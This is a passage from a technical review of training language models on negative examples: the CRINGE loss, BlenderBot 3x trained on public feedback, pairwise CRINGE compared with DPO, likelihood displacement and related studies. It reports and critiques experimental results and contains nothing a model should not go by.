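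Adolphs and colleagues also checked safety with the Perspective API, an outside service that scores text for toxicity. The share of replies it rated safe was 77.2% for the baseline, 93.8% for unlikelihood training, 97.5% for the CRINGE loss after one round and 99.9% after the full loop. The improvement in safety therefore also appears under a second classifier. But DIRECTOR scored 100.0%, so this check does not support the claim that the full loop is safer than DIRECTOR.

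The paper has no human ratings of safety. Arora and colleagues did collect some for DIRECTOR, and judges rated 107 of 150 replies (71%) safe, compared with 54 (36%) for the baseline. The classifier had rated at least 90% of DIRECTOR's replies safe, and 61% of the baseline's. DIRECTOR was safer by both measures, but the judges were considerably stricter than the classifier about both models.

The researchers list other limitations. The labels limit what the method can achieve, and a model trained on people's judgements inherits their biases. They also assumed in their experiments that nobody mislabels replies on purpose, although some users of a public chatbot will be "trolls" who do.

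### BlenderBot 3x and feedback from the public

In August 2022, Meta put BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters, on a public website for adults in the United States, who could give each reply a thumbs up or down. About 30% of the users tried to provoke the chatbot or sent it toxic messages. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, used conversations from the site and the CRINGE loss to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x.

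The raw feedback from users was unreliable. Crowdworkers judged 46% of the replies that users had marked inappropriate to be good, along with 53% of those marked nonsensical. Training directly against every thumbs down would have penalized many decent replies. The researchers instead trained a reward model on crowdworkers' labels, users' labels and existing safety data, and used it to label all the chatbot's replies.

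They first compared methods on a 3-billion-parameter version. The table shows how many of its new replies the reward model rated good and their F1 score against replies written by experts.

| Replies added to the training data | Rated good | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 16.52 |
| Good and bad, by users' own labels | 85.1% | 15.22 |
| Good only, by the reward model | 90.3% | 16.64 |
| Good and bad, by the reward model | 90.4% | 17.48 |
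| The same, with a second round | 94.5% | 17.76 |

For the second round, the paper's text gives 90.4%, apparently by mistake. In the first round, ordinary likelihood training on the good replies produced nearly all of the gain in the share of replies rated good. Adding the bad replies with the CRINGE loss raised that share by only 0.1 points, though it improved F1 more. The second round helped more, but the researchers report no second round with good replies alone, so we can't attribute its gain to the bad examples. The reward model was again rating replies from a model it had helped to train.

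Crowdworkers rated 85.3% of the full-sized BlenderBot 3's replies good before CRINGE training, and 88.7%, 90.9% and 94.4% after one, two and three rounds of it. On the public website, the share of replies that got a thumbs up rose from 2.12% to 3.47%, while thumbs down fell from 1.63% to 1.40%. These results are the best evidence that people found the chatbot better after the whole procedure. They don't isolate the effect of the loss, because the researchers had no full-sized model trained on good replies alone for comparison, and they also tightened the labelling along the way. The newsletter Import AI (2023) noted that the experiments also don't show whether the feedback had to come from real users or whether AI-generated feedback would have worked as well.

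One of the smaller experiments by Xu and colleagues tested training on bad examples without suitable good ones. They added the chatbot's unsafe replies as negative examples. In the most hostile conversations, 64.8% of its replies were then safe, barely more than the original model's 64.2%. The share of replies that the reward model rated good fell from 90.4% to 71.3%, and the chatbot often wrote incoherent messages. Their explanation is that the loss had taught the chatbot what not to say on sensitive subjects but not what to say instead.

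So they added a polite refusal after each unsafe message as a good example. With one fixed refusal, 99.4% of replies in the most hostile conversations were safe, but the model also refused in harmless conversations, and only 39.7% of its replies overall were rated good. They then varied the refusals to mention the topic, and used the CRINGE loss to discourage refusals in safe conversations. That model gave safe replies 99.6% of the time under the most hostile prompts, and the reward model rated 90.4% of its replies good, as many as before the safety training.

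## Pairwise CRINGE and the comparison with DPO

BlenderBot 3x improved once each unsafe message came with an acceptable reply to imitate. A preference pair supplies an alternative for every prompt. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, adapted the CRINGE loss to such pairs. They start from the margin,

$$M = \log p(y^w \mid x) - \log p(y^l \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y^w$ the preferred reply and $y^l$ the rejected one. A negative margin means that the model is more likely to write the rejected reply. The pairwise loss is

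$$L_{pair} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{b - M}{\tau}\right)\bigl[L_{CE}(y^w) + \alpha L_{Cr}(y^l)\bigr]$$

The bracket holds the binary CRINGE objective, which is likelihood training on the preferred reply plus α times the token-level CRINGE loss on the rejected one. The factor in front is a gate, which the sigmoid function σ keeps between 0 and 1. The gate closes as the margin grows, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still gets wrong. The setting b determines the margin at which the gate is half open, and τ determines how gradually it closes.

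The equation sums the log-probabilities of a reply's tokens, but the code printed in the same paper averages them. The table shows how much this matters for two 50-token replies, with the first-round settings b = −10 and τ = 10.

| Summed margin | Gate, using the sum | Gate, using the average |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.26 |

With averages, the gate has nearly the same value for every pair. It still affects training, because widening the margin closes the gate slightly, which lowers the loss. Training therefore raises the log-probability of the whole preferred reply and lowers that of the whole rejected reply, in addition to the bracket's effect.

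This second effect probably puts more pressure on the rejected reply than the first. Xu and colleagues found that α, the weight on the token-level contrast, worked best between 0.005 and 0.01. The gate's weight is (1 − gate)/τ times the loss in the bracket. If that loss averages 1 per token, the gate's weight is about 0.73/10 = 0.073, about seven times an α of 0.01. It would be larger with summed margins.

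### How DPO differs

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from reinforcement learning with human feedback. That procedure trains a reward model on people's preferences, then trains the language model to earn high rewards without moving too far from a reference model, usually a copy of itself before this stage. They showed that the best model for any given reward function satisfies a simple relation. The reward for a reply equals β times the log of how much more probable the reply has become than under the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two replies to the same prompt share that term, so it cancels when one compares them, and no separate reward model is needed. In terms of the margin, the DPO loss is

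$$L_{DPO} = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,(M - M_{ref})\bigr)$$

where $M_{ref}$ is the reference model's margin for the same pair and β controls how far the trained model may move.

| | Pairwise CRINGE | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | None | A frozen copy of the starting model |
| Preferred reply | Likelihood training, scaled by the gate | Has to gain only relative to the rejected reply |
| Tokens of the rejected reply | Each contrasted with a likely alternative | No alternative supplied |
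| Weight on the negative part | α of 0.005 to 0.01, plus the effect of the gate | Equal to the weight on the preferred reply |

Because of the reference model, DPO's weight on a pair depends on how much the margin has changed, while the CRINGE gate depends on the margin's current size. At the start of training the margin equals the reference margin, so DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. If β is 0.1, the weight falls to 0.12 once the margin has widened by 20. A pair that already had a margin of 20 at the start gets a weight of 0.5 from DPO but 0.05 from a CRINGE gate that uses sums. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version of DPO without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate. Xu and colleagues saw no such problem with their own method, even though it has nothing to hold the model near its starting point.

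### The repetition test

For their first comparison, Xu and colleagues returned to repetition in the medium-sized GPT-2. They had the model continue web text twice, once with greedy decoding and once with beam blocking, and kept the cases where the greedy version repeated a three-token sequence. They treated the beam-blocked version as the preferred reply, which gave them 49,285 pairs without human labelling. They then used these pairs to train the model to favour the beam-blocked text.

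With greedy decoding, the original model produced 15.2 repeated 3-grams per reply, compared with 0.9 in human text. One round of pairwise CRINGE lowered this to 1.39, and one round of binary CRINGE to 1.18. Binary CRINGE reduced repetition slightly more but also lowered quality. Its F1 score for overlap with human text was 11.3, below the original model's 11.7, while pairwise CRINGE reached 12.4. After a second round of CRINGE training, pairwise CRINGE and DPO performed similarly on this task. Both came close to the human rate of repetition, and pairwise CRINGE scored slightly higher on F1.

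### AlpacaFarm

The second comparison used AlpacaFarm, a 2023 benchmark for training models to follow instructions. Xu and colleagues started from a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, already trained on 10,000 demonstrations, and trained it on 10,000 human-labelled preference pairs. For a second round, the new model wrote four replies to each of 20,000 further instructions, and a reward model picked the best and the worst to make a new pair. A language model then compared replies to 805 prompts with those from OpenAI's older Davinci-003. The table gives the share of comparisons won, averaged over three training runs.

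| Method | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Binary CRINGE | 45.9% | 47.7% |
| Pairwise CRINGE with an on-off gate | 47.8% | 49.9% |
| DPO | 50.2% | 53.6% |
| Pairwise CRINGE | 52.0% | 54.7% |

PPO, the reinforcement learning method that was then standard, scored 48.5%, and the model trained only on demonstrations scored 36.7%.

The paper's headline comparison is 54.7% for pairwise CRINGE after two rounds of training against 50.2% for DPO after one. The second round adds 20,000 instructions and a reward model. When both methods get the same number of rounds, pairwise CRINGE leads by 1.8 points after one round and 1.1 after two, compared with 4.5 in the headline comparison.

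Differences that small could easily be chance. If each of the 805 judgements is like a coin toss, the standard error is about 1.8 points for one run's win rate and about 2.5 for the difference between two runs. Averaging three runs of each method would reduce the standard error of the difference to about 1.4 if all the judgements were independent. They aren't quite independent, because every run answered the same prompts, but using the same prompts for both methods also cancels some of the noise. On any of these assumptions, the matched leads are too small to establish that pairwise CRINGE is better. Tuning has effects of the same size, with the one-round result falling from 52.0% to 50.9% when b was set to 0 instead of −10.

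Pairwise CRINGE did better in a version of the test where language models labelled the pairs, with a win rate of 50.6% after one round against 46.8% for DPO. However, the DPO figure came from a single run reported by AlpacaFarm's creators, so the two results are less directly comparable.

Pairwise CRINGE's advantage over binary CRINGE is much firmer, at 6.1 points after one round and 7.0 after two. Both methods learned from the same replies, so the gain came from treating them as pairs. The on-off gate, which drops pairs whose margin is already large enough, recovered only about a third of the one-round gain. The smooth gate is meant to drop those pairs too, but it also has a gradient that pushes the two replies apart. This extra gradient may explain the difference, as Xu and colleagues also suspect. If so, much of pairwise CRINGE's success comes from comparing whole replies, as DPO does.

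### What Weston's group used next

Xu and colleagues introduced the two-round version of DPO, which they called Iterative DPO, as a comparison for their own method. Weston's next papers used Iterative DPO instead of that method.

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, credit the training loop to Xu and colleagues but replace the fixed reward model with the language model itself. Their 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model wrote four replies to each new prompt and scored them out of five. The researchers paired the highest- and lowest-scoring replies and trained on these pairs with standard DPO, without adding a likelihood term. Iteration 1 was ordinary training on human-written examples, and iterations 2 and 3 used DPO. The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4% over the three iterations. The method did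 not improve mathematics or logical reasoning.

Reasoning was the subject of Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, which also has Weston as its last author. They had a Llama 2 chat model write 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 school mathematics problems, then paired solutions that reached the right answer with ones that didn't. This time they changed the loss,

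$$L = L_{DPO} - \alpha\,\frac{\log p(y^w \mid x)}{|y^w|}$$

where $|y^w|$ is the length of the preferred solution and α is 1. The new term is ordinary likelihood training on that solution. Pairwise CRINGE had included such a term from the start, so in this respect the group moved DPO closer to its own earlier method.

| First-round training | Accuracy on school mathematics |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
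| DPO alone | 61.8% |
| Likelihood training on correct solutions | 65.2% |
| DPO plus the likelihood term | 73.1% |

Three more rounds raised accuracy to 81.6%. On harder competition problems, DPO alone scored 12.4%, about the same as the untrained model's 12.5%, while the combined loss reached 17.7%.

This is some of the clearest evidence that training on bad examples helps. When Pang and colleagues trained only on correct solutions, the probability of incorrect ones rose as well, presumably because right and wrong solutions share most of their wording. Training on the rejected solutions too counteracts that. But DPO alone did worse than likelihood training alone, and the log-probability of the correct solutions fell during DPO training.

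### When the preferred reply also becomes less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the margin between the preferred and rejected replies, so it can fall while both lose probability. Suppose each reply starts with a log-probability of −40. If the preferred one drops to −45 and the rejected one to −60, the margin widens from 0 to 15 and the loss falls. Other replies must then have gained probability.

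Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. When they trained the small OLMo-1B model on a single prompt to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely.

Their explanation starts from how a model computes logits. The model represents the text so far as a vector (a list of numbers) and has another vector for each token. A token's logit is the dot product of the two, which is larger the more they point the same way. Training on one pair moves the text's vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. For example, suppose "No" is (2, 1), "Never" is (2, −1) and "Yes" is (−2, 1.5), where the first number represents negation. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference is (0, 2), because their negation components cancel. Adding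 a tenth of this difference to the text's vector raises the logit of "No" by 0.2 and that of "Yes" by 0.3.

The same thing can happen with whole replies. Razin and colleagues trained chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of the models' own answers. In over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, so the training often penalised one refusal in favour of another. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 74.4% of the requests before training and 33.4% afterwards. A smaller Gemma model's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Adding a likelihood term, as Pang and colleagues had done, prevented the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs whose two answers the model represented most differently worked better, raising refusals above their original level. The researchers think displacement is often harmless in general instruction training, where the replies that become more likely may be as good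 as the preferred one.

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that one training step on a single pair worked as intended, while a step on a whole dataset lowered the probability of many preferred replies. They attribute this to replies having similar meanings, so that an update for one pair affects others. Razin and colleagues' one-prompt experiments show that the probability of preferred replies can fall without a large dataset, at least when training continues for many steps.

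A related account describes what happens when training lowers the probability of an already improbable token. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, and training lowers the log-probability of the last. A full step lowers its logit by 0.95 and raises the others by 0.60, 0.25 and 0.10, which changes the probabilities to 0.71, 0.21, 0.07 and 0.01. The most likely token gains probability, while the middle two lose it even though training didn't target them. Ren and Sutherland named this the squeezing effect because, according to *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025), probability ends up on the output in which the model was already most confident.

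In DPO, the push in favour of the preferred reply cancels this effect for the other tokens wherever the two replies share the same preceding text. Once the replies diverge, it no longer cancels the effect at the rejected reply's tokens. Because the model uses the same parameters for both replies, updates from those tokens can also affect the preferred reply. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images as well as text, attributes the problem to "easy negatives", rejected replies that the model already tells apart from good ones but that still produce large updates. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also attributes the problem to the negative updates, and proposes a change to the optimiser.

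Whether pairwise CRINGE also suffers from displacement is an open question, since Razin and colleagues tested DPO and a variant called IPO, but not CRINGE. Two features might reduce the problem. In the four-token example, the CRINGE loss's token-level push on the 0.05 token would be only 0.08 if it drew the most likely alternative, compared with 0.95 above, and pairwise CRINGE also trains directly on the preferred reply. But its gate lowers the log-probability of the whole rejected reply in the same way as DPO, and drawing alternatives from the model's most likely tokens can itself concentrate probability on them. Tracking the log-probabilities of both replies during training could show whether displacement occurs.

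### How much the negative examples contribute

Recent studies disagree about how much bad examples matter, partly because they measure different things. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that better preferred replies consistently improved the DPO-trained model, while the quality of the rejected replies made little difference. They argue that a rejected reply adds little information if the preferred replies would rarely resemble it.

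*How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* reported large gains from plausible wrong answers, but with a very different set-up. It trained one copy of a model on right answers and another on wrong ones, then chose the option that the first copy rated highest relative to the second. On school science questions, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 60.0% before training, 66.3% after training on right answers, and 81.2% with the second copy added. Even wrong answers taken from an unrelated test raised accuracy to about 70%. The combined system can't easily write text, so the result shows that wrong answers help a model choose between options, but not that they improve its replies. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) applies the idea to written reasoning, and trains a separate model to produce plausible but wrong solutions as negative examples.

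The strongest results for negative examples in generated text come from mathematics. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained models only on their own wrong answers to problems. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with its long reasoning mode turned off, then solved 94.0% of test problems at the first attempt, against 93.9% with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that uses both right and wrong answers. Training only on right answers did not improve this model. It raised another model's first-attempt accuracy but made its answers less varied, so that with more than eight attempts per problem the trained model solved fewer problems than the original.

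In Zhu and colleagues' analysis of a single token, the penalty pushes a wrong token with probability p down by p(1 − p) and raises the others in proportion to their probabilities. This is the push from the 2019 unlikelihood loss multiplied by 1 − p. Jiang and colleagues had criticised unlikelihood training for raising other tokens that the model gives high probability, but Zhu and colleagues use the same behaviour to explain the penalty's success, because a model that can already do much of the mathematics has good alternatives among those tokens.

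*Mirage or Method?* (2025) supports that reading. Training only on wrong answers worked about as well as training only on right ones on tasks where the model was already strong, but worse on logic tasks where it was weak.

The role of negative examples can also change during training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, checked at intervals whether each half of the DPO loss was moving the model towards the answers it would eventually give. On prompts like those in the training data, most of this movement came from the positive half, which favours preferred replies. On prompts from a different collection, the positive half contributed more at first, and the negative half, which penalises rejected replies, contributed more later. Removing the negative half early or the positive half late lowered the model's win rate, so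 each seems to help even when it is moving the model away from its final answers. In PPO and GRPO, the negative half moved the model away from its final answers throughout training, which the researchers interpret as keeping the model open to alternatives.

These experiments covered DPO, reinforcement learning and related methods, but not the CRINGE loss.
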